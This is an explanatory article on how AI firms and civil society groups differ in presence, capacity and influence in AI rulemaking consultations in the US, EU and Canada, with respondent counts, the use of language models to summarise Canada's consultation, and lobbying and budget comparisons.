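# Unequal resources of AI firms and civil society in rulemaking consultations

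## What is an AI rulemaking consultation, and what does it take to be heard in one?

In a rulemaking consultation, a body that writes rules formally asks outsiders for input before it finalises the text. Legislatures tend to write statutes in broad terms and leave the detail to government agencies or, in Europe, partly to private standards organisations. These bodies consult because they rarely know an industry as well as the people who work in it. They rely heavily on outsiders for rules on artificial intelligence, because many of the relevant experts work for the companies that the rules will bind.

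Respondents include AI developers, firms that use AI, trade associations, universities, private individuals and civil society organisations. A civil society organisation is a non-profit body that speaks for a public interest, such as consumers, workers, rights or safety. Trade associations fall outside the term because they represent their members' business interests, though many are also non-profits. Any count of each group depends on where the counter draws this line. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, puts trade groups and civil society in separate categories. Official categories can be looser. When the European Commission (2024) invited people to help draft a code for AI models, it grouped civil society with organisations of copyright holders.

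### The American routes

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies turn them into specific rules, mostly by notice-and-comment rulemaking. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving the terms or substance of the proposed rule or at least a description of the issues. "Interested persons", in practice anyone, can then submit written data, views or arguments. After considering the relevant material, the agency adopts a final rule, which is binding law, with a concise general statement of its basis and purpose. The Supreme Court stated the agency's duty a little more strictly in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), saying that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. The agency does not have to agree with them.

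One AI example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a Commerce Department proposal that would have required companies to report to the government on advanced models and large computing clusters. It came out in September 2024 and comments were due by 11 October, so a group with nobody already working on the subject had about a month to find the notice, understand it and write a useful comment.

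Section 553's exemptions include military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, general statements of policy, and cases where the agency finds "good cause" to skip the procedure. Agencies sometimes consult anyway. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), the US consumer protection and competition agency, took comments until 31 July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Because policy statements are exempt, section 553 did not require the FTC to invite comments or to consider the ones it received.

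A request for information (RFI) comes earlier. It is an agency's call for views and need not lead to a rule. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), the White House's science office, issued one on reforming AI regulation in September 2025. Anyone may reply, but an RFI proposes no rule, so the duties to consider comments and explain the outcome do not apply, and the agency can do nothing with the replies. Some RFIs do produce guidance or reports. Tran and colleagues restricted their study to 40 dockets (the public files of individual rulemakings or requests, including the comments received) that had drawn a government response of this kind. Replying to an RFI is attractive because nobody has drafted anything yet, so commenters do not have to get existing wording changed.

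### The European routes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments then amend and adopt. Before proposing a law, the Commission may consult the public through a questionnaire or a more open "call for evidence". It may also run targeted consultations, in which officials choose whom to ask. Under its plan *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission will try to consult the public only once on each initiative. It may also shorten the standard 12 weeks for a questionnaire to as few as six when it runs other consultations on the same subject. In exceptionally urgent cases, the responsible commissioner can waive the usual steps.

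The EU treaties require the Commission to consult broadly, but most of the details of how it does so are in its own guidelines. The Commission publishes a summary of the replies but is not bound by them, and the resulting proposal has no legal force until Parliament and Council adopt it.

Civil society groups object to the targeted formats in particular. In a June 2026 open letter, the digital rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) and its co-signatories complained that the European Commission usually invites only businesses to its new "reality checks", meetings on how rules work in practice, and that the meetings lack transparency. The Commission presents reality checks as one way of consulting "diverse stakeholders". According to the EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), the Commission was still revising its guidelines when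 it answered the letter, so the practice could change.

A code of practice is a voluntary text that AI providers can follow to show that they meet certain duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under *Article 56*, the European Commission's AI Office may invite providers of general-purpose models and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". This wording gives the regulated firms a more central role, though in 2024 the AI Office opened applications to take part in drafting the first such code to all these groups. The AI Office must aim to ensure that a code takes due account of the interests of everyone concerned, including affected people. This duty is fairly soft and does not require the Office to answer each submission.

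Until 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by a binding measure and give it general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Providers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

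Harmonised standards are technical standards written at the European Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the law it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who then have to disprove conformity. These standards can matter a great deal in practice. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but leaves it largely to standard-writers to work out what to measure and how.

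The European Commission described how standards are made in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. For AI, two of them, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft. Once the committee finishes, the Commission checks the text against the law and the request. It can decline to cite the standard but cannot rewrite the technical content. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. After that, a member state or the Parliament can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

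Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. EU law recognises and funds four "Annex III organisations" to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. Any stakeholder may also comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Article 40 of the EU AI Act makes balanced representation an aim, but leaves the participants in standard-setting to pursue it themselves.

Outsiders can read a US docket to see who asked for what, but JTC 21 has no comparable public record. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that releasing the preparatory material would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. JTC 21's standards have the strongest legal effect of any European text short of legislation, yet their drafting is the hardest to trace. There has been time to take part, however. The European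 Union has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, partly because the standards were late.

### Presence, capacity and influence

People who complain that industry "dominates" a consultation may mean any of three gaps, and they often offer evidence of one as proof of another.

Before publishing its 2026 plan, the European Commission asked for views on its own lawmaking methods and received 288 replies. Business associations sent 100 and companies 22, while NGOs sent 65, trade unions 12, and consumer and environmental organisations nine. Business therefore sent 122 replies and civil society groups 86, a real but not enormous gap in presence.

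Capacity means the money, staff and expertise behind each participant. A volunteer's two-page letter and a long submission with commissioned economic modelling each count as one reply. In a standards committee, capacity is mostly the hours a participant can put in over years. All four Annex III organisations follow the AI work in JTC 21, but the European Commission says the environmental one seems to monitor it without joining the technical discussions. The Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among these organisations' main difficulties, even with EU funding.

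To measure a group's influence on the wording of a rule, a researcher needs the draft, the group's request and the final text, as well as some reason to think that the request caused the change. Even a well-staffed group can take part without changing the text. A group can also get everything it wanted without having influenced the result, because officials already agreed with it or a richer participant asked for the same thing.

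This distinction matters when choosing remedies. Reserving a committee seat for consumers gives them a presence, but does little if nobody can afford to prepare for the meetings. Paying for an expert helps with capacity, but the committee may still outvote or ignore that expert.

### Olson's argument, in small numbers

The standard explanation for these gaps comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would cost one firm $50 million and save 50 million people $2 each. The savings total $100 million, so on these figures society gains by adopting the rule.

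Suppose that a thorough, expert comment costs 200,000 dollars to prepare and shifts the chance of adoption by one percentage point in the direction its sponsor prefers. That shift is worth two cents to one member of the public and 500,000 dollars (1% of 50 million) to the firm, so the firm comes out ahead by paying for the comment.

The public as a whole should still want to pay, because one point is worth a million dollars to it, five times the price of the comment. Each person's share of the bill would be 0.4 cents. But each person gets the saving whether or not they contribute, so each does better by free-riding, or leaving the others to pay. Collecting 0.4 cents from each of 50 million people would also cost far more than 0.4 cents a head. In general, a participant pays alone only if the shift in probability multiplied by *its own* stake exceeds the cost. The total stake on its side doesn't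 affect that decision, so a larger interest spread across many people can lose to a smaller one held by a single participant.

Some of the argument's limits are visible in the consultations above, since sixty-five NGOs answered the Commission's call. Olson himself argued that large groups that do organise offer members something private, such as insurance or a journal, or can compel people to join. Foundations and governments also pay for advocacy, as the EU does with the Annex III organisations. And many people join a cause because they care about it, so two dollars is the wrong measure of their stake.

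Firms free-ride as well. If the same 50 million dollar cost is split evenly among 100 companies, one percentage point is worth 5,000 dollars to each, so none of them will pay 200,000 dollars for a comment. They need a trade association, which has to persuade them to pay dues. But if one company bears half the total cost, its percentage point is worth 250,000 dollars. It will pay for a comment alone, even though the other 99 benefit for free, and will presumably ask for the wording that suits itself. The advantage should therefore go to those with concentrated stakes, not to business in general. A start-up with a small share of a large industry's costs may comment almost as rarely as the public does.

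Even where Olson's argument holds, it predicts who will make the effort to comment but not who will win, because officials don't have to count comments as votes and may have a legal duty to protect people who never commented.

### Why agreement with industry does not prove capture

Tran and colleagues define regulatory capture as regulated firms exploiting their position to bend the rules in their own favour or to protect the power they already hold. They treat information capture, in which firms gain control through the volume and complexity of what they submit, as a separate matter. For regulatory capture to have occurred, the firms' position must have shaped the rule. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Tran and colleagues point out that a match between the final text and the industry's wishes does not prove that it did.

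A rule can match what a company asked for even if the company has not captured the regulator. The company may have correctly pointed out that a required test is impossible to run, or consumer groups may have asked for the same change. Companies may also ask only for what they expect to get, which makes them look more powerful than they are.

An agency may also be acting on instructions from the White House. The FTC proposed its policy statement on state AI laws after an executive order from President Trump directed it to issue one. If the final version pleases AI developers, their comments may be the reason, but the order is probably a better explanation. Lobbying might have shaped the order, but that would have happened before the docket opened, so reading the comments would not reveal it.

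A large developer can oppose a reporting rule in public and still gain from a version expensive enough to keep smaller rivals out of the market, so public opposition does not rule out regulatory capture.

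## Who answers public calls for comment on AI?

In the largest American and Canadian consultations on AI, most respondents were private individuals. Among the organisations that replied, companies and their trade associations usually formed the biggest group. People who disagree about whether industry dominates these consultations often do so because some count all respondents and others count only organisations.

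### The counts

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked 34 questions about how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), breaks down the replies.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) has the fullest count for three other early consultations: NTIA's 2024 request on open model weights (AI models that anyone can download and run), an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, and a Colombian consultation on a roadmap for ethical AI. It lists the published respondents and groups them by how they described themselves.

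In early 2025 the White House asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 replies. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that about 755 of them came from organisations and academics. Canada ran a 30-day online consultation on its next AI strategy in October 2025, and its industry ministry, ISED, published the figures in *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026).

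| Consultation | Replies | Individuals | Companies and trade associations | Non-profit groups | Universities and research bodies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI accountability, 2023 (historical) | over 1,440 | about 1,250 (87%) | about 84 (6%) | about 65 (4%) | about 26 (2%) | NTIA |
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 (historical) | 510, of which 447 published | 161 (36%) | 136 (30%) | 65 (15%) | 66 (15%) | Aaronson and Moreno |
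| US, open model weights, 2024 (historical) | 326 | 241 (74%) | 39 (12%) | 17 (5%) | 25 (8%) | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 (historical) | 73 | 1 (1%) | 18 (25%) | 3 (4%) | 42 (58%) | Aaronson and Moreno |
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | about 9,300 (92%) | part of the 755 | part of the 755 | part of the 755 | NITRD, IAPP |
| Canada, AI strategy, 2025 | over 11,300 | 83% | 22% | no separate category | 13% | ISED |

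The Canadian percentages overlap because they come from two different survey questions. The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, was also large, with more than 11,500 responses.

The rows marked historical predate 2025. The two American ones also relate to a policy that ended when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI in January 2025.

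Turnouts above 10,000 appear only in the later consultations. In the American case, the reason seems to be copyright. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried that AI developers infringe copyright when they train models. NITRD counted only 333 replies to a request for views on the federal plan for AI research. Officials had promised to consider the Action Plan letters for that plan too, so some people had no reason to write twice. Still, the large turnouts probably reflect how well creative workers mobilised more than general public interest in AI rules.

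Business sent a similar share of the replies from organisations in three consultations, with 48% at NTIA in 2023, 46% at NTIA in 2024 and 48% in Australia. Non-profit groups sent 37%, 20% and 23%, so there were between 1.3 and 2.3 business replies for every non-profit reply. In Colombia, by contrast, academics far outnumbered every other group, and only three civil society organisations took part.

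These ratios are rough. A trade association with a thousand members counts once, as does a coalition letter from 50 charities. A company can also comment both in its own name and through each association it belongs to.

Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for advertising their calls poorly, and note that under 1% of each population replied. That percentage is weak evidence, because no consultation of this kind comes close to 1%. The 10,068 Action Plan replies amount to about 0.003% of Americans. Their stronger point is that respondents tend to be people who already follow policy closely. In Colombia, four-fifths of respondents reported expertise in education, research or innovation.

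Some consultations also include meetings. Australia held roundtables and an online town hall with 549 participants in total, more than the number of written submissions. The government released no details of who attended, so outsiders cannot tell whether business was better represented in those meetings than in the written submissions.

### What the Canadian categories hide

In Canada, 83% of participants said they were replying as individuals and 17% on behalf of an organisation. When ISED asked people to describe themselves, 19% chose business representative and 3% industry association. If the same people answered both questions, some who identified with a business must have replied as individuals. The "individual" share may therefore include founders and employees with a commercial stake.

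ISED counted members of civil society under "other" rather than in their own category. That group made up just under 6% of the total and also included software developers, engineers, artists, actors, writers, educators and librarians. Another 2% were privacy advocates or legal professionals. These figures are not enough to estimate how many civil society organisations took part.

The ministry's headline figure of 64,600 "responses" is the number of answers to individual questions. The 11,300 participants each answered fewer than six of the 26 questions on average. ISED's web page on the consultation puts information technology and cybersecurity at 35%, directly after saying that more than 11,000 Canadians took part. That 35% is a share of the 1,860 participants who named a sector, which amounts to 645 people, or about 6% of everyone who replied.

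### How filtering changes the largest group

Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments from 40 US dockets and kept 2,664. Business was the largest group among those kept, with 709 comments, or 27%. Those 709 are about 5% of the original total, although business may also have sent some of the short comments that the researchers removed.

Nearly all of the reduction came from excluding anything shorter than two pages. This removed 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them written by individuals. Tran and colleagues did not know who sent the other 2,125, but most were form letters, typically of little more than a hundred words. They then removed files without readable text, attachments such as news articles, and exact or near duplicates within a docket.

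Treating near-duplicate comments as one loses information about the people who sent them. For example, an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small animation company sent the same template letter, with a few words changed, accusing large AI companies of taking their work without consent or payment. The two had separate livelihoods, and each had decided to take part.

The two-page minimum makes sense for Tran and colleagues' purpose, because they wanted to know what evidence commenters cite, and a single paragraph rarely cites any. They also relied on earlier research that found little influence from mass-comment campaigns. But the filtered corpus is a misleading measure of who participates, because the minimum favours people who have the time or staff to write that much.

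Tran and colleagues took some comments from NITRD's website, so their corpus probably includes the Action Plan letters. If it does, that one request supplied most of the 13,698 comments, and the large majority of individuals among the commenters may reflect a single copyright campaign more than participation across 40 dockets.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, filtered the Action Plan replies much more lightly and got a very different result. They discarded only 485 of the 10,068, as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One discarded comment stated that "AI has no place in the future of America", which is arguably a view on policy. Of the 9,583 replies they kept, 16 came from what they call Big Tech and 249 from other technology companies and venture capital firms, so the whole technology sector accounted for less than 3%.

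Carvão and colleagues label the remaining 9,318 replies, 97% of the total, "civil society". The category includes private individuals, universities, governments, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. IAPP's count of organisations implies that roughly 95% of this group are individuals. The 97% figure is therefore not evidence that civil society organisations outnumbered industry.

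### Industry did not ask for one thing

Carvão and colleagues' study is more useful on disagreements between companies. They read 45 submissions closely and used a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the full set by type of respondent and by "worldview". The six worldviews included "accelerationist" (fast development with little regulation) and "safety advocate" (priority for preventing long-term and catastrophic risks). Each submission could have two.

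Before the full run, the researchers compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched for about 99% of respondent types but only about 85% of worldviews. Matching labels can also both be wrong, so the worldview totals deserve some caution. The close reading is more reliable, though it covers a small, hand-picked sample.

Nearly every technology company in that sample wanted the United States to lead in AI, and many wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put speed first, while Microsoft and IBM gave more weight to public trust, documentation and voluntary risk management. Anthropic wanted the government to require safety tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

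Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, whereas Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain weights. A tally of "industry" comments on export controls would count both together despite this disagreement.

Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's likely effects, a "gut punch to startups". Some smaller technology companies were less hostile. Workday and ServiceNow supported the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency.

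The trade associations' positions were closer to those of established technology companies than to those of venture capital. One would expect this if large members pay most of an association's bills and therefore have the most say in its comments. However, Carvão and colleagues examined only six associations and did not look at who funds them.

The advocacy groups in the sample wanted different things. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American civil rights coalition, asked for enforceable bias audits, whereas companies rarely mentioned discrimination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted agencies to consult the public before adopting AI tools.

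### What the Action Plan took up

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the letters with the finished plan. They cleaned the text of the letters and applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. They then looked at which topics were common among individuals, academics, the private sector and other groups, and which of those topics appeared in the plan.

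Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while the other groups were more concerned with how AI is developed. Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the plan mainly reflects private-sector concerns about security, policy and development, and represents individuals' concerns less well.

This is evidence of only a fairly loose resemblance between the comments and the plan. Topic modelling identifies subjects rather than positions, so a company that wants fewer export controls and one that wants more can both match a plan that discusses export controls. The method also cannot separate influence from prior agreement. The order that commissioned the plan had made American dominance in AI the goal before anyone sent in a comment.

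IAPP's comparison used only the 755 replies from organisations and academics. Three popular requests appeared in the plan: more AI education and training, more energy and data centre capacity, and closer cooperation between government and the private sector. Three others were about as common, but the plan contained nothing on copyright, no proposal for a federal privacy law and no real guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

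Organisations also failed to get several things that many of them wanted, so the plan did not simply favour business over individuals. Some of its priorities had little support in letters from either group. For example, only a few organisations had raised "woke AI", yet the plan made it a top priority. The White House seems to have taken what suited its existing programme and added its own ideas. If so, companies did better than individuals largely because they wanted more of what the administration already intended to do.

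### How officials read the replies

NTIA received about 1,440 comments in 2023, few enough for employees to read every one. But its report almost entirely omitted copyright, which many commenters had written about, because the patent and copyright offices were already working on it. People who write to the wrong agency can waste their effort this way, and newcomers are presumably more likely to make that mistake than a company with a Washington office.

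Canada had eight times as many participants and used AI to process their answers. ISED used a commercial survey tool and large language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes, and staff checked the work at several stages. ISED then wrote its public summary from the models' output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others directly. ISED says that using AI this way saved months.

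ISED reports a success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers, so up to about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers could be missorted. Errors spread evenly would hardly change the overall picture, but if the models mostly missort unusual opinions, the summary would lose the views that a consultation is supposed to reveal. ISED asked outside researchers about its method, and they suggested ways to look for minority opinions.

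Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objects in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the ministry did not disclose its prompts, its classification criteria or how its staff checked the results. Readers also cannot tell which passages a model wrote. Attard-Frost adds that respondents could not opt out of AI processing, and that American companies built three of the four models used for a strategy meant to strengthen Canadian sovereignty.

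The most serious objection is that the summary doesn't show how many people held each view. It includes recommendations for both strong regulation and faster, lighter procedures without showing which had more support. In *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit tried to fill this gap by counting keywords in the entries. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Productivity, which is prominent in the official summary, came up in 21%, compared with 27% for environmental harm.

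Those figures are only a crude check. BetaKit counted words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm, but a respondent can use either word approvingly. ISED also asked about "ethically grounded" research and about risks, so some people may have repeated the wording of its questions.

The government had also appointed a task force of 28 experts, and ISED summarised their 32 reports with the same system. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared that summary with the reports and found that it played down the experts' disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The summary presented trust and safety as a goal they all shared. Geist, a Canadian law professor, used AI-generated summaries for part of the comparison, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the government's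 summary. But anyone can check it, because the government published all the expert reports.

ISED's report directs readers to the dataset of survey answers, which BetaKit used for its count, although Geist wrote that the answers, unlike the expert reports, were not public. Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* credits the ministry for publishing the raw data and disclosing that it had used AI. Critics could have made few of the objections above without those disclosures.

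Some critics had given up on the process before the summary appeared. Attard-Frost recounts that more than 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more balanced task force and a rewritten survey. The consultation lasted only thirty days, and many of the questions required specialist knowledge of subjects such as how to commercialise research or how much computing capacity the country needs. Several signatories later organised a rival "People's Consultation on AI".

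AI processing can leave a better record than Canada's did. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it extracts. The system produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 supporting quotations from 4,322 replies to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. It also found concerns outside its predefined categories, such as age verification and censorship by payment companies. With an archive like this, respondents could check how the software had labelled their own replies.

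## How much money and how many staff does each side bring?

Meta spent $26.29 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, almost nine times as much as OpenAI. Companies don't usually publish what they spend on answering consultations, so lobbying disclosures are the nearest available measure of their resources. The measure is rough because the disclosures cover every subject a company lobbies on and, in the United States, mostly leave out the cost of writing comments.

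### Lobbying in Washington

Issue One, an American non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiled most of the figures below from federal filings. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives the annual totals, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the quarterly ones. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) adds Anthropic's 2025 total and a more exact quarterly figure for Meta. The Amazon figures are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

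| Company | 2025, $ million | April to June 2026, $ million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 | Issue One, Axios |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, The Next Web |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.62 | 5.3 | Issue One, Issue One |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 3 | Issue One, Issue One |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.25 | Issue One, Issue One |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 | Axios, Issue One |
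| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.2 | Issue One, Issue One |

Alphabet's 2025 total is lower in other counts, at $13.10 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, so a count that misses one would be too low.

Four years ago, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, and Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta and Microsoft have larger lobbying budgets, but these changed less in 2025, when Meta's grew by about 8% and Microsoft's fell by 2%.

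*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's lobbying spending at $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026. Sources disagree on the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) gives $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO, a government watchdog, may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count them twice because a company with its own lobbyists already includes those fees in its total. The Albanian outlet 24 ore (2026) gives nearly $6 million for the third quarter, which fits the table better.

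Six of the companies (all except Amazon) together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, according to Issue One. Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. Many of the lobbyists work for outside firms with other clients, and 31 represented at least two of the six companies, so the total does not amount to 324 full-time jobs. Not all of them work on AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure that quarter, as well as AI transparency.

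Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients of all kinds paid lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The true figure could be higher or lower. Lobbying firms don't have to divide their fees by subject, so a client that mentioned AI alongside tax and trade may count in full, and the search terms included "robotics" and "autonomous vehicles". But the total leaves out spending on companies' own staff and on advisers who never register. The defence company TurbineOne, for example, pays a lobbying firm for strategy on AI messaging, and neither has to disclose the fee.

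### Why a docket comment does not count as lobbying

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act* of 1995 requires reports on "lobbying contacts" and the work that supports them. A private conversation with a senior official about a proposed rule is a lobbying contact, but the Act exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding and replies to a Federal Register notice that are sent to the official named there. A company can therefore spend $200,000 on a docket comment without reporting any of it, but must report the cost of preparing the same analysis for a private meeting with a deputy secretary.

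The law also excludes many private conversations. In the executive branch, it covers contacts with White House staff, political appointees and other high-ranking officials, but generally not with the career employees who draft most rules. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A policy specialist can therefore write comments all year without having to register.

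The American figures mostly measure lobbying rather than consultation. They are still informative, because a company that can afford 86 lobbyists can presumably afford someone to write comments. But the ratio between two companies' lobbying budgets may be quite different from the ratio between their spending on consultations.

Federal totals also exclude lobbying in the states, where much American AI legislation starts. SOMO's *The United States* quotes an advocate who counted about a hundred people lobbying on the floor of California's Capitol in the last days of the 2025 session, half of them against a single bill on automated decisions. Trade associations such as TechNet joined the companies' own lobbyists. At the federal level, these associations file under their own names, and TechNet reported $440,000 for the second quarter of 2026. Lobbying totals also exclude election spending, which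 Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts at over $180 million from AI companies and donors before the 2026 midterms.

### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU's Transparency Register, in which lobbyists declare their spending and staff, uses a wider definition of lobbying. Under the 2021 agreement that governs the register, lobbying includes taking part in consultations, preparing position papers and commissioning research. EU figures are therefore more useful for studying consultations, though they still combine spending and staff across all subjects.

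In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying, put the digital industry's declared lobbying spending at €151 million a year. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) describes this as a rise of more than 50% in four years. The total covers 733 registered groups, according to TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025). Those groups declared the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that 437 people held passes to the European Parliament.

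LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) has newer figures, but only for organisations that declare at least €1 million in lobbying spending. The 23 in the tech sector declared €73 million, which can't be compared directly with the earlier €151 million because that total included smaller spenders. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Technology spent the most of any sector, but finance was fairly close behind at €66.75 million, so AI rules are not unusual in attracting heavily funded lobbies.

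Companies declare their lobbying spending as a range rather than an exact sum, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains that the €151 million total uses the bottom of nearly every range, which biases it downwards. LobbyControl also suspects that many companies under-report, and argues that its league table is probably an underestimate.

Its own evidence is more mixed. After the two groups complained about suspect entries in 2025, the register's staff investigated. The resulting corrections added €2.45 million to declared spending across all sectors, but they also cut €23.1 million from other entries and removed entries worth another €22.2 million. The corrections for over-reporting were about 18 times as large as those for under-reporting. LobbyControl now removes implausibly high entries before counting, which partly solves this problem, but the raw register's figures can evidently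 be much too high or much too low.

Companies also fund organisations that speak in their own names. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, lists trade associations, think tanks and start-up groups that take money from large technology companies and often argue for similar positions. Several of them told SOMO that funders have no say over their conclusions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, one of the think tanks, called the suggestion that they do "intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had sometimes criticised its funders. This could well be true, but the companies would still gain, because they can choose to fund people who already agree with them. A company's own entry may therefore understate the resources behind its position, while a total that includes every association may count some membership fees twice.

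### What consumer, rights and labour groups have

In the EU register, non-profit groups that don't represent commercial interests declare their total budget instead of their lobbying spending. The total includes rent, accounting, fundraising, court cases and public campaigns, so comparing it with a company's lobbying budget makes the non-profit look better resourced than it is.

Even on that generous basis, the groups are small. EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, had a budget of roughly €2 million a year in the early 2020s. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington also had budgets in the low millions. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, had larger budgets, of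 around ten million or less. The groups' staffs ranged from about 20 to about 50 people, including those who do no policy work. These figures are rounded and somewhat old, so they indicate orders of magnitude but are not reliable enough to rank the groups.

Meta therefore spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than any of these groups spent in total. The gap is smaller for the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying that year, comparable to the entire budget of a small rights group.

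The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, takes in well over $100 million a year. But unions exist mainly to organise workers and bargain for them, and their policy staff have to cover wages, pensions and workplace safety as well as AI rules. A union can have a large budget and only one or two people who follow AI.

American tax law also affects the comparison. It limits how much charities may spend on lobbying for or against legislation, and those that choose the main spending test can spend at most $1 million a year. Comments on agency rules don't count towards the limit, so a charity that concentrates on such comments may report very little lobbying while doing a lot of consultation work. The two sides aren't fully separate either, since CDT accepts donations from technology companies.

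### From budgets to hours

Meta declared €10 million for EU lobbying, while EDRi has a budget of about €2 million. These figures are a poor measure of capacity until they are converted into working time.

The digital industry's €151 million pays for 890 lobbyists, or about €170,000 per full-time lobbyist, including consultants, offices and events. At that rate, Meta's budget would pay for 59 people. Suppose EDRi spends €80,000 per person, which gives it a staff of 25, and half of them work on policy. Suppose also that both organisations spend a quarter of their policy time on AI, and that over three months one person works 420 hours after holidays and ten AI consultations are open.

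| Step | Meta | EDRi |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | €10 million, lobbying only | €2 million, all activities |
| Full-time staff it pays for | 59 | 25 |
| Staff on policy | 59 | 12.5 |
| Equivalent staff on AI | about 15 | about 3 |
| Hours on AI in the quarter | about 6,200 | about 1,300 |
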